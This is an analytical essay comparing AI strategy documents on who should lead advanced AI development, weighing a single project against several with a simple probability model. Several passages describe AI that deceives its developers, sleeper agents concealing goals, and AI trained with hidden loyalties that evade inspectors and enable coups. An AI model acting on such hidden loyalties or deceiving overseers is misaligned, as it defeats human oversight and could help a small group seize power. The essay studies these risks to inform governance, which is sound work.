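# Who Would Lead Advanced AI: Assumptions About the Leading Actor in AI Strategy Documents

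## Who would lead, and why the answer matters

AI strategy documents are essays, scenarios and institutional designs about how the world might get through the arrival of AI far more capable than today's. Academics, researchers at small nonprofits and former employees of AI companies write most of them. Some reach people in power. JD Vance, the US vice president, read the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Nearly every author has to address whether one project should build the most advanced AI or several should build it side by side.

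People who agree about the danger can still answer that question differently. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, all treat AI beyond human ability as a real prospect. They all take seriously the chance that its developers lose control of it, and they worry that China will steal it. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls a US government project the "only sane" option. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson guess, with a lot of uncertainty, that merging the Western efforts into one would do more harm than good.

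Much of the gap comes from whom they imagine running that single project. Aschenbrenner pictures the American state, with its courts, constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders, and he compares it with a startup whose chief executive answers to almost nobody. Hadshar and Davidson picture a body that has absorbed its competitors and works very closely with the White House. They ask what would stop it from ignoring its checks and balances once it held that much power. The *leading actor*, or leader, is the government, company or international body that an author expects, or wants, to build the most advanced AI first.

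### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, but more precise definitions vary. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Hadshar require AGI to match the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill adds that the AI must do the work more cheaply than people do. A system that matched the best human experts but cost more than their salaries would meet the 2025 definition but not the 2026 one, so two people who both expect "AGI by 2028" may be expecting different things. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

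Misalignment means that an AI's goals differ from those its developers intended. It can happen because developers train a very large neural network on text and tasks, adjusting it until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its goals in directly. In *AI 2027*, a company writes down the rules and principles it wants its AI to follow and trains the AI on them, but it has no direct way to check whether the training worked. One of its models fabricates data less often as training goes on, and the staff cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

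Concentration means that one project, or very few, controls the most advanced AI, while diffusion means that several independent projects have AI of comparable strength. Supporters of each tend to admit its costs. *AI centralization and the one ring* is a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, but it acknowledges that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate high safety standards.

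Authors who discuss a single project differ on the territory it would cover. Hadshar and Davidson ask about one *Western* project, which would leave any Chinese project in place. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, want one project for the whole world, with all other advanced development illegal. Someone could, without contradiction, support a single Western project as a counterweight to China and oppose a world monopoly.

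How much it matters who leads depends heavily on how much a lead is worth. In most technologies a six-month lead is a modest advantage, but it might be worth more in AI because AI can help with AI research. *AI 2027* measures this speed-up with a multiplier. At 1.5, a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. Suppose the multiplier reached ten at the leading company while a rival six months behind still worked at the ordinary pace. By the time the rival had covered those six months, the leader would have done five years' worth of algorithmic research. The leader might turn this into military superiority, or it might use some of the lead to pause for safety work and still be ahead afterwards. The speed-up could also turn out to be modest. The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which accounts for about half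 of current progress, and a rival that steals the leader's model catches up at once. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes among the possible outcomes one in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and governments cope easily.

### Competence, accountability and intent

The question "Can we trust the leader?" covers two qualities, and a leader can have one without the other. *Competence* is the leader's ability to keep the AI secure and under human control while developing it. *Accountability* means that others can see what the leader does and can stop, correct or replace it.

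A sports club's treasurer keeps accurate accounts but has never shown them to anyone. Another club elects its treasurer every year and reviews the books at each meeting, but the sums are wrong every time. The first club needs an auditor to deal with the secrecy, the second needs a bookkeeper to correct the sums, and swapping these remedies would help neither club.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, succeeded technically but was secret even within the government. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed and that Vice President Harry Truman did not.

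An incompetent leader in advanced AI may let thieves copy its models, or may train a misaligned AI and lose control of it. An unaccountable leader may make no technical mistakes and use an obedient AI to seize power, giving one person or a small group control that nobody can later remove.

Authors who favour a particular leader often trust it in one respect and doubt it in another. Aschenbrenner says he is unsure that a government project would be competent. He recalls that early in American atomic research, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for funding and got only $6,000. But he trusts the institutions around the government, which have restrained it for a very long time.

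Improving a leader on one count can also make it worse on the other. MacAskill expects a coalition of countries to constrain each member's power, but he lists bureaucracy, and the incompetence it may bring, among the drawbacks. Secrecy involves the reverse trade-off. Hausenloy and colleagues would put researchers in an isolated facility, compartmentalize their work and threaten leakers with prison. This should help prevent the theft of dangerous models, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to learn what the facility was doing.

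The third element is *intent*, meaning what the leader wants to do with the AI. The treasurer who hides the accounts may be honest, in which case the members would be fine but would have no way of knowing it. Intent matters most where accountability is weak, and rapid AI progress could weaken accountability everywhere, because courts, legislatures and regulators need time to act. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world may have to handle the resulting challenges far faster than human institutions are designed to. Bostrom argues that the faster things move, the more the outcome depends on the "values and competence" of the particular people in key positions.

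Many authors nevertheless leave intent unstated. Aschenbrenner writes that the United States will need its government for this task "regardless of the Administration", which amounts to trusting the institutions to cope with whatever a president wants. Hausenloy and colleagues would give their consortium a mandate to build AI as safely as possible rather than as soon as possible, but this assumes that the directors will want what the mandate requires. MacAskill is more explicit than most. He supposes that few leaders of democracies want authoritarian rule, and that a coalition of them is therefore safer than a single one. That may be too optimistic, but readers can dispute the assumption because he states it.

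### The main documents and their leaders

Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, on 4 June 2024, according to *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), a sceptical reading of the essays. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be in charge of AGI development through what he calls The Project. The leading companies would merge into it more or less voluntarily, and a coalition of democracies would form around it.

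*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a story of the next few years, with dated events and two endings. Its five authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to write it. The leading AI developer in the story is OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, published *Open Global Investment* as a working paper in July 2025. The leading actor in his model is also a company, or several companies, but people and governments around the world could buy shares, and the host government would set the rules. In a preamble for the forum LessWrong, Bostrom describes the model as basically the status quo, or rather as something that the status quo partly approximates.

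Proposals for an international leader differ widely in ambition. In October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed MAGIC, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published *Building CERN for AI* in 2025. It is a blueprint for a European public laboratory, named after the particle physics centre near Geneva. Member countries would control the laboratory, which would work alongside private companies rather than replace them.

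In March 2025, MacAskill and Hadshar used a different model, Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies built a satellite communications network in the 1960s. In January 2026, MacAskill turned the idea into a concrete plan with nine founding countries, in which the United States would hold 52% of the votes.

In their December 2024 note on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson analyze the choice but don't favor a particular leader. The most recent of the main documents is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence until 2040, and the plan spreads power across more companies and countries, as Axios reported.

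### Forecasts and recommendations

Some of these documents predict who will lead, and others propose who should. *AI 2027* states that its scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that it aims for predictive accuracy. *AI 2040*, by the same group, calls itself a recommendation and not a prediction. A private company leads in the earlier work and two governments take charge in the later one, but this does not necessarily mean the group changed its views, because the two works answer different questions.

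MAGIC and the CFG laboratory are recommendations. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether their moratorium is politically feasible, which a forecaster could not do. Other works are not clearly forecasts or recommendations. MacAskill and Hadshar ask how an international project should look *if* there is one, and they decline to claim that there should be. MacAskill tentatively recommends such a project only in the 2026 note. Bostrom offers his model mainly for comparison with others, and says that he does not have a very high level of conviction in it. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, some with a single dominant developer and some with many, against which policymakers can test their plans.

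Evidence against a forecast may have no bearing on a recommendation. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked the predictions in *Situational Awareness* against events up to 21 May 2026. By then, the companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars and no coalition of democracies had formed, although some of the deadlines run to 2027–28 or later. These results count somewhat against Aschenbrenner as a forecaster of politics, but they are very weak evidence about whether a government project would be a good idea.

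Aschenbrenner is the hardest author to classify because he both predicts and recommends a government project. He describes his main claim as descriptive, but he also argues that private companies are unfit for the job and that The Project is the best of a bad set of options. The recommendation rests partly on the forecast. If a government project is inevitable, the remaining choices are when it starts and how well it runs, and Aschenbrenner concludes that earlier seems better. Hadshar and Davidson reject the claim that it is inevitable, which makes having several well-regulated companies an option again.

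Others can also turn a forecast into a proposal. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

Readers who overlook the difference between forecasts and proposals will tend to judge the forecast leaders unfairly. OpenBrain has poor security, cuts corners on safety and keeps its best models to itself because it is a guess at how a real company would behave under pressure. MAGIC has excellent security and puts safety before speed because it is the institution its proposers would like to exist. Side by side, they make international bodies look far more trustworthy than companies, in good part because one is a prediction and the other is a wish. It would be fairer to compare OpenBrain with a forecast of how an international consortium behaves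 once its members start to quarrel, or MAGIC with a company designed as carefully as its supporters could manage, which is closer to what Bostrom provides.

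## How a view of the leader becomes a verdict on concentration

Few strategy documents fully explain their case for or against a single project, but most use roughly the same reasoning. A good outcome requires that humans keep control of the AI and that nobody uses it to take over. A single project seems better for keeping control because it has no rival to outrun and only one set of models to guard. Several projects seem better for preventing a takeover because each can obstruct another's bid for power. Authors who picture the single leader as careful and well supervised will mostly see the benefits of merging projects, while those who picture it as reckless or unsupervised will mostly see the drawbacks.

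A simple calculation shows where the view of the leader enters this reasoning and how much that view would have to change for the verdict to change.

### A model with two probabilities

Let *c* be the chance that humans keep control of the AI, and let *a* be the chance, given that they do, that nobody uses it to seize power. The chance of a good outcome is then c × a. Roughly speaking, c depends on the developers' competence, while a depends on their accountability and, where that is weak, on their intent. Write c1 and a1 for a world with one project, and cn and an for a world with several. One project is better when

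c1 × a1 > cn × an

Dividing both sides by c1 gives the level of accountability at which a single project breaks even:

a1* = cn × an / c1

As an illustration, suppose three projects are racing, each has a 0.85 chance of keeping control of its own AI, their failures are independent, and any failure is fatal for everyone. All three must then keep control, so cn is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61. If an is 0.9, because the projects keep one another in check, the chance of a good outcome is about 0.55.

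If one careful project with a c1 of 0.9 replaces them and its a1 is also 0.9, the chance of a good outcome rises to 0.81 and merging looks like an excellent idea. If its a1 is 0.5, the chance falls to 0.45 and merging looks like a mistake. The break-even a1 is about 0.61. Two people could agree on every technical question here and still disagree about the merger, only because one imagines a leader with an a1 of 0.9 and the other imagines one with an a1 of 0.5.

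Low competence can also reverse the verdict. A single project with an a1 of 0.9 but a c1 of only 0.6 scores 0.54, slightly worse than the three racing projects. If c1 is below 0.55, no amount of accountability can make up for it, because a1 would have to exceed 1.

The break-even point, and therefore how much accountability people demand of a leader, also depends a lot on how hard they think misalignment is to prevent. Suppose each racing project has only a 0.5 chance of keeping control and the single project has a 0.55 chance. The single project then breaks even at an a1 of about 0.20, so a pessimist about misalignment could rationally back a leader who would probably seize power. For an optimist who puts these chances at 0.97 and 0.98, the break-even point is about 0.84.

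Multiplying a by c is valid even if the two are related, because a is defined as a chance *given* that humans keep control. But a measure that changes one will often change the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI do what its developers want would also make it more useful to a would-be dictator. If developers can always correct an AI's goals, so can anyone who takes their place. Suppose a new technique raises c1 from 0.9 to 0.95 but lowers a1 from 0.7 to 0.6. The chance of a good outcome falls from 0.63 to 0.57, even though humans are more likely to keep control. The trade-off isn't inevitable, and they think that less racing, or compulsory risk assessments by outsiders, would plausibly reduce both dangers.

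The model also treats all bad outcomes as equally bad. Someone who thinks a permanent human dictatorship would be much better or much worse than an AI takeover would need to weight the two differently.

### The case of a single Western project

The most careful general analysis of the choice is still the note by Hadshar and Davidson, published by Forethought in December 2024. It covers most of what would determine c and a, though it gives no formula. Hadshar and Davidson define centralizing as either merging all existing Western projects or shutting down all but the leading one. They mostly equate "Western" with American, since they expect no serious developers outside the United States and China. They look at racing, power concentration and information security.

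Merging Western AI developers into a single project would end most of the rivalry between them, although teams inside the project might still compete. The benefit depends on how harmful the rivalry is. Companies in a hurry may neglect safety, but they also have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Regulation could also restrain them without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to reduce racing, but maybe not by a lot.

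Economists have since modelled this rivalry more formally. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has each company choose how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. An early arrival improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any company ruins all of them, so each one bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. A company will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

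N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With two companies this hurdle is 5.0% a month, and with three it is 8.3%. Under a common rule that binds every company it is only 0.25%, because somebody will win the prize however slowly they all go.

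With Gan's baseline numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 6% under the common rule, 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan fitted the model to reproduce the 75% figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so these are not estimates of the real risk. The pattern across them is more informative than their levels. In this version of the model, the total hazard at any given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies, so extra companies add risk only by making everyone move faster. The arithmetic above leaves out this effect, because it keeps each project's 0.85 the same no matter how many rivals the project has.

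With only one company (N = 1), the hurdle is again 0.25%, so that company would go as slowly as several companies under the common rule. A binding rule could therefore do as much as a merger to keep control, while leaving several projects to check one another. But the rule would have to be extremely strict, stretching the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69 and cutting capabilities research to 0.06% of computing power. If it could delay AI by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who might not follow the rule.

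Companies might sometimes slow down without a rule requiring it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Their strategies depend only on how far each firm and safety research have progressed. The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not, and at intermediate levels either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built, because one can then cheat and build a lead before its rival reacts.

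An older model reaches the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In *Racing to the precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, information about the other teams can increase the danger, as can extra teams and extra enmity. The models probably differ because those teams choose their level of safety only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. Real companies can respond too, so the newer model seems closer to reality. But it assumes that both firms know how large the risk is. Firms that underestimated it would keep racing when they ought to stop, so it would be unwise to count on self-restraint.

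Pooling all the Western computing power might lengthen the American lead over China and leave more room to slow down later, which would favour merging the projects. But Hadshar and Davidson argue that China might respond by merging its own projects, or by trying to slow the Americans down, for example with a blockade of Taiwan. They also think a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and that a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause at the crucial moment. They conclude that merging could help or hurt overall.

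**Information security.** The main worry is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, because anyone who copies them has the AI. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would also be a more tempting target, and China might start seriously trying to steal the weights sooner. The project could even employ more people than all the companies it replaced. Hadshar and Davidson give the example of a government project with 1,000 employees replacing three companies with 100 each.

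A commenter on their note gave an example with invented numbers, in which a thief has a 50% chance of breaking into a single project. Against three projects, the thief has to split the effort, so the chance falls to 33% for each, but the chance that at least one break-in succeeds rises to 70%. This is the same weakest-link reasoning that reduced three chances of 0.85 to 0.61. A co-author replied that several projects only need to be secure enough, not as secure as one, and expected the US government to be able to provide strong security for between two and five. I give this reply less weight because security standards differ among frontier companies, and a thief can target the company with the worst.

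Merging projects would probably concentrate power, though it is unclear by how much. A merged project would have more resources than any of its predecessors, and fewer outsiders would have the technical knowledge to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else weaker by comparison. It would probably also be closer to the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

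The government could try to prevent this by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or by barring the project from political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson think such limits would be weaker than competition. A company with rivals has to sell its products to survive, while a monopoly shares its products because of a policy that somebody can reverse.

They tentatively oppose centralizing because it would concentrate power, though they also warn that no one should be very confident that a merger would be good. In terms of the model, they believe c1 is not much higher than cn, and a1 is considerably lower than an. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, so a merger could reduce it only a little. One commenter argued that the whole verdict depends on this low estimate. A co-author replied that even someone much more worried about misalignment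 should be unsure about a merger, because it could make the race with China worse.

They say they would change their minds if it proved impossible to secure several projects, if regulation failed to slow the companies down, or if China lacked the computing power to respond to a merger. They would also reconsider if somebody designed a single project that could reliably share its services and resist a coup, but they hadn't yet seen a convincing design.

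Forethought's note also gives reasons to doubt that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs push towards fewer projects, but if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two. If one company got so far ahead that the others no longer mattered, the government could make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much computing power. Governments often control defence technology through contracts, without running the work themselves.

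The note's most practical conclusion is that the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. The worked example supports this, since the single project's score ranged from 0.45 to 0.81 depending on the kind of project.

Some commenters on the note judged concentration almost entirely by what they expected of the leader. One abandoned a draft of a similar analysis after thinking about whom the incoming Trump administration would appoint to run the project. The commenter expected someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers, and saw little point in weighing the other considerations. Another doubted that a single project would be well managed, arguing that good AI research depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to debug and how teams share what they learn, and that the best of several competitors would probably make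 these decisions better than a monopoly would. That is a reasonable argument about the speed of research, but it works less well for safety, because if any one failure is fatal, the worst-managed competitor matters more than the best.

### More gambles or more chances

Another commenter thought the note had left out an important argument for merging. The commenter compared building an advanced AI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned AIs. More projects mean more draws, and so a higher chance that somebody draws a misaligned AI, even if nobody is racing. The argument relies on attack being easier than defence. Humans are easy to kill or threaten, so an aligned AI that arrives three months before a misaligned one may not be able to protect them. The commenter wanted one tightly controlled process that inspects each AI drawn, uses any aligned one to improve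 the odds of later draws, and draws again only when it is safe.

Davidson answered in the discussion that one good project might make the others safer. It could find a reliable way to align powerful AI and share the method. It could show by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, which would probably make every developer and regulator take the problem more seriously. Or it could work out a safe way of developing AI that still makes money, leaving other companies no excuse for developing it unsafely. He would rather have five projects of which two had solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. He expected this effect to outweigh the added risk from having more projects for the next few years, but thought the balance could easily reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons.

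The commenter was not persuaded that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors, and had seen little sharing of that kind so far.

The verdict on concentration depends largely on how one project's failure or success affects everyone else. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models two cases, one in which every developer carries its own independent risk and one in which only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Two other possibilities are that all the projects share the same flaw, so they succeed or fail together, and that a single success rescues everyone. The table applies each assumption to the three projects from the worked example, keeping an and c1 at 0.9.

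| If three projects each have a 0.85 chance of keeping control | cn | Accountability a single project needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures are independent and any one is fatal | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Only the winner can cause a disaster | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| All three succeed or fail together | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Any one success rescues everyone | 0.997 | 0.997 |

The last two columns match only because an and c1 happen to be equal. Under the first assumption, a moderately accountable leader is enough to justify a merger, but under the last, the leader would have to be almost certain not to abuse its power. The top row probably overstates the case against diffusion, since companies train their models in similar ways and are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The bottom row surely overstates the case for diffusion, because a solution that arrives late or stays secret doesn't help anyone.

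Davidson and the commenter also disagreed about what "centralization" means. The commenter thought that regulation strict enough to prevent reckless gambles would amount to centralization, since one authority would decide who may train which models. Davidson preferred to keep the term for a world in which only one project does pre-training, the large initial stage of training, because that would give one organisation sole control of the technology. On his definition, several licensed companies under a strict regulator count as diffusion, and the regulator could stop a dangerous training run without owning the companies' AI.

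Some time later, the commenter had become more pessimistic after seeing companies release models that blatantly lied and customers keep using them. The author agreed, and added that other conversations had made them more worried about racing. The author still thought that two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six. The model can produce this ranking if most of the gain in accountability comes with the second project. Suppose a is 0.6 with one project, 0.85 with two and 0.95 with six. Suppose also that c is 0.9 for a single project, and that when there are two or six projects, each has a 0.85 chance of keeping control. The chances of a good outcome are then about 0.54 with one project, 0.61 with two and 0.36 with six.

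### What accountability has to prevent

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes what the number *a* stands for. Davidson worked on this report too, so it explains the fear behind the 2024 note more than it independently confirms that fear. The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, well beyond what existed when it came out.

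Even dictators currently need many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out policies and workers have to keep the economy running. If enough of them refuse, the ruler loses power. AI that could do all of these jobs, and that obeyed one person, would remove this check. This could happen without a plot. A president may want obedient AI because it is efficient, or may have a legitimate claim to command military robots as head of the armed forces. In a war, the army might deploy the robots before anyone had settled whether they should follow the law or the president when the two conflict. A coup would not require the whole army to consist of robots, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

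Some AI systems might appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. Forethought explains how these hidden loyalties could spread. The head of a project replaces human researchers with obedient AI, then orders it to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, and some eventually end up in the government or the army. By then, inspectors may be relying on weaker AI than the developer has, and may find nothing. Researchers have already trained AI "sleeper agents" that conceal their goals until they can act on them, although at the time of Forethought's report this deception was basic and easy to detect.

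A small group could also have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. This could happen if one project is far ahead of the others, or if a few people inside a project demand unrestricted use of its models and keep everyone else out on security grounds. The group could use the AI to invent weapons, break into the army's computer systems or plan a political campaign that nobody else could match. Exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties easier to create and harder to detect.

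Forethought names heads of state and military officials as possible plotters, alongside AI project executives. A chief executive, like the one in a variant of *AI 2027*, would be well placed to plant hidden loyalties in AI systems. A president could instead centralize AI development for national security, keep the best hacking tools for a small circle, and use them against the army's own robots when the legislature resists. A president might also avoid open force and use AI to watch opponents, prosecute them selectively and find legal grounds for emergency powers. Moving AI from a company to a government therefore changes who could seize power without removing the danger. Unlike a chief executive, a president can be voted out, but a president with this kind of AI could also use it to win elections.

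Having several projects doesn't guarantee safety either. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, if many people have access to such AI, any of them could try to subjugate the rest. More projects mean more people who could attempt this, but also more who could stop them. The projects protect against it only if they are roughly equal in strength. Three companies provide little protection if one is a year ahead of the others and AI is doing most of the research, so aₙ should not be set at 0.9 just because there are several projects.

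Still, Forethought considers the risk significantly higher with only one project. Outsiders would lack comparable AI to search for hidden loyalties, and the project's own inspections would be unreliable because the inspecting AI might be disloyal too. Every government department and military unit would depend on the same supplier, so one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect them all. Forethought accepts that a single project could reduce racing and theft, but recommends avoiding centralization unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

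### Safeguards and their limits

*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes that AI systems should obey the law, refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties, and not serve one party's interests when the government uses them. It also proposes that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. To enforce these rules, outside auditors would examine the models and their training data, and security measures would have to hold even against the project's own chief executive. Developers would tell legislators from all major parties what their AI can do and give several independent groups access to it, with tighter restrictions on the most inherently dangerous capabilities.

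One objection is that a leader who wanted to seize power would start by removing the safeguards. Forethought replies that a leader can't remove all of them alone, because a government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement. It also expects many potential plotters to be opportunists, who would try only if they had an easy opening. This seems right about opportunists, but a determined head of state can pressure the company to agree.

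Several of the safeguards also need more than one developer. An army can't buy from independent suppliers if there is only one, and AI systems from different projects can't monitor each other if there is only one project. Merging the projects would remove these protections, and the merged project's other institutions would have to make up for the loss.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes what such institutions might look like. It assumes that the US government has already centralized AI development, and takes no position on whether it should. Congress would authorize a board of technical experts to approve or block the training of new models. Staff would have to make a positive case that the AI was safe before starting each new stage, and either they or the leadership could call an emergency pause. A researcher could raise concerns anonymously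 through a representative. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a US intelligence system called CRITIC, which in its first year cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Most of this would make a single project more competent but would do less to make it accountable, because the warnings go mainly to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch and the project's own auditors. Warning them makes sense if an AI is behaving dangerously, but if the danger is a plot among senior officials, some of them may be involved. The report also calls for a plan for internal power grabs and stronger protection of whistleblowers. Much would depend on whether the board and Congress could still refuse a president who controlled the AI.

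Davidson has suggested a compromise in which a single project does only the pre-training and safety testing, and more than five companies then adapt and sell the models. The project could not charge monopoly prices or use its AI for lobbying, and it would face no pressure from Western rivals to cut corners. He says more work is needed to determine whether anyone could keep the project within these limits. The project would still hold the original models, so the companies would depend on it to keep sharing them.

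The same difficulty affects any plan to concentrate AI now and spread the power later. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on AI and the distribution of power, credits the long success of the United States to its checks and balances rather than to presidents who were "saints or geniuses". It argues that developers have to build the distribution of power into AI from the start, and warns that centralized means may fail to produce a decentralized future. A leader might sincerely promise to share the technology once the danger has passed, but by then the leader could be too powerful for anyone to enforce the promise.

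## A democratic government as leader: Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner's case for The Project in *Situational Awareness* begins with a forecast that hundreds of millions of AGIs could automate AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI and would make existing armies obsolete. In a June 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared the change to going from cavalry to fighter jets in a couple of years, and then to nuclear missiles a few years later.

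His preference for government leadership depends on this speed and on the presence of foreign rivals. He told the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, that if AGI had arrived in 2005, when no other power could challenge the United States, there would have been more room for private development. He also accepts that ordinary regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly. Someone who expects a slow transition can therefore reject The Project and still accept what he says about companies and constitutions.

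Kannegieter warned in 2024 that leaders who think they are in an existential contest that will end within a few years could rationalise almost anything to win it. One example was American support for coups in Latin America during the Cold War. Many of Kannegieter's technical reasons for expecting slower progress now look weak, but the warning doesn't depend on them. It arguably applies more strongly if the race is real, because officials would then have a genuine emergency to invoke.

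### From espionage to a coalition

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's most concrete argument for a government project is the need to prevent theft, and he considers security enough on its own to require one. In 2024 he thought AI companies' defences were so weak that China could copy both their models and the research behind them, leaving the United States with no lead. He doubts that any private company could protect its model weights once Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. Researchers would need extreme vetting, constant monitoring and rooms built for classified material, and the data centres would eventually need physical protection from attack.

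I think this supports government protection much more than a merger. Intelligence agencies could guard several companies, and Aschenbrenner said in the interview that the agencies would, at the very least, have to run the companies' security. A government also could not fix the problem quickly by taking over. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, found that American data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components. Moving that production to the United States would take years.

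The argument for a merger is mostly about who could give the AI orders. Aschenbrenner compares a chief executive with superintelligence to a private citizen with a nuclear arsenal. The executive could plausibly overthrow the government without the cooperation of the company's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. An unvetted employee might also misuse the AI without anyone noticing. He thinks competition would offer little protection, because training clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars would leave only two or three companies at the frontier, each racing to build weapons before the others.

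Aschenbrenner also thinks that safety decisions during this period will resemble decisions in a war. In his example, alignment tests give ambiguous results, and there are signs that the next generation of AI might go wrong. The project could delay its next training run by three months to learn more. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. No safety standard written years earlier would settle what to do. Separate companies might each press on for fear of the others, whereas a single project could decide to give up some of its lead to improve safety. Aschenbrenner doesn't claim to know whether it would decide well.

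In the final part of his argument, Aschenbrenner proposes two tiers of international partners, each with a nuclear precedent. The inner tier follows the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. In the AI version, Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain, and other NATO allies would add their industry. Aschenbrenner expects these allies to provide talent and machines, and to act as a check on how the coalition uses superintelligence.

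The outer tier is modelled on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. The coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with a wider group of countries, including some that are not democracies, and commit not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on uses with military potential. The United States would lead this regime and, if necessary, enforce it. Aschenbrenner particularly wants to stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to hold the world hostage.

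The Quebec Agreement is a discouraging precedent for allies who want a lasting check on The Project. In 1946 Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain, and in 1948 Britain gave up its right to veto American use of nuclear weapons. By then the Americans had the bomb and the British had little to bargain with. Allies who make essential chips or equipment would have leverage while The Project was still building its computers, but probably much less once it had an AI that could design substitutes.

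Countries in the outer tier would be in an even weaker position, because they would depend on a promise from a coalition they could not resist, and on American politics. Forethought points out that if one country gained extreme dominance through AI, a coup there could effectively give its leaders control over the rest of the world. Both the foreign and domestic halves of Aschenbrenner's plan therefore depend on his trust in American institutions.

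### Contractors, Congress and a return to private life

Aschenbrenner expects the Project to be closer to a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the state than to a government department, perhaps set up through defence contracts. The companies would merge more or less voluntarily, much as they made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. The companies' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that build weapons to the government's requirements.

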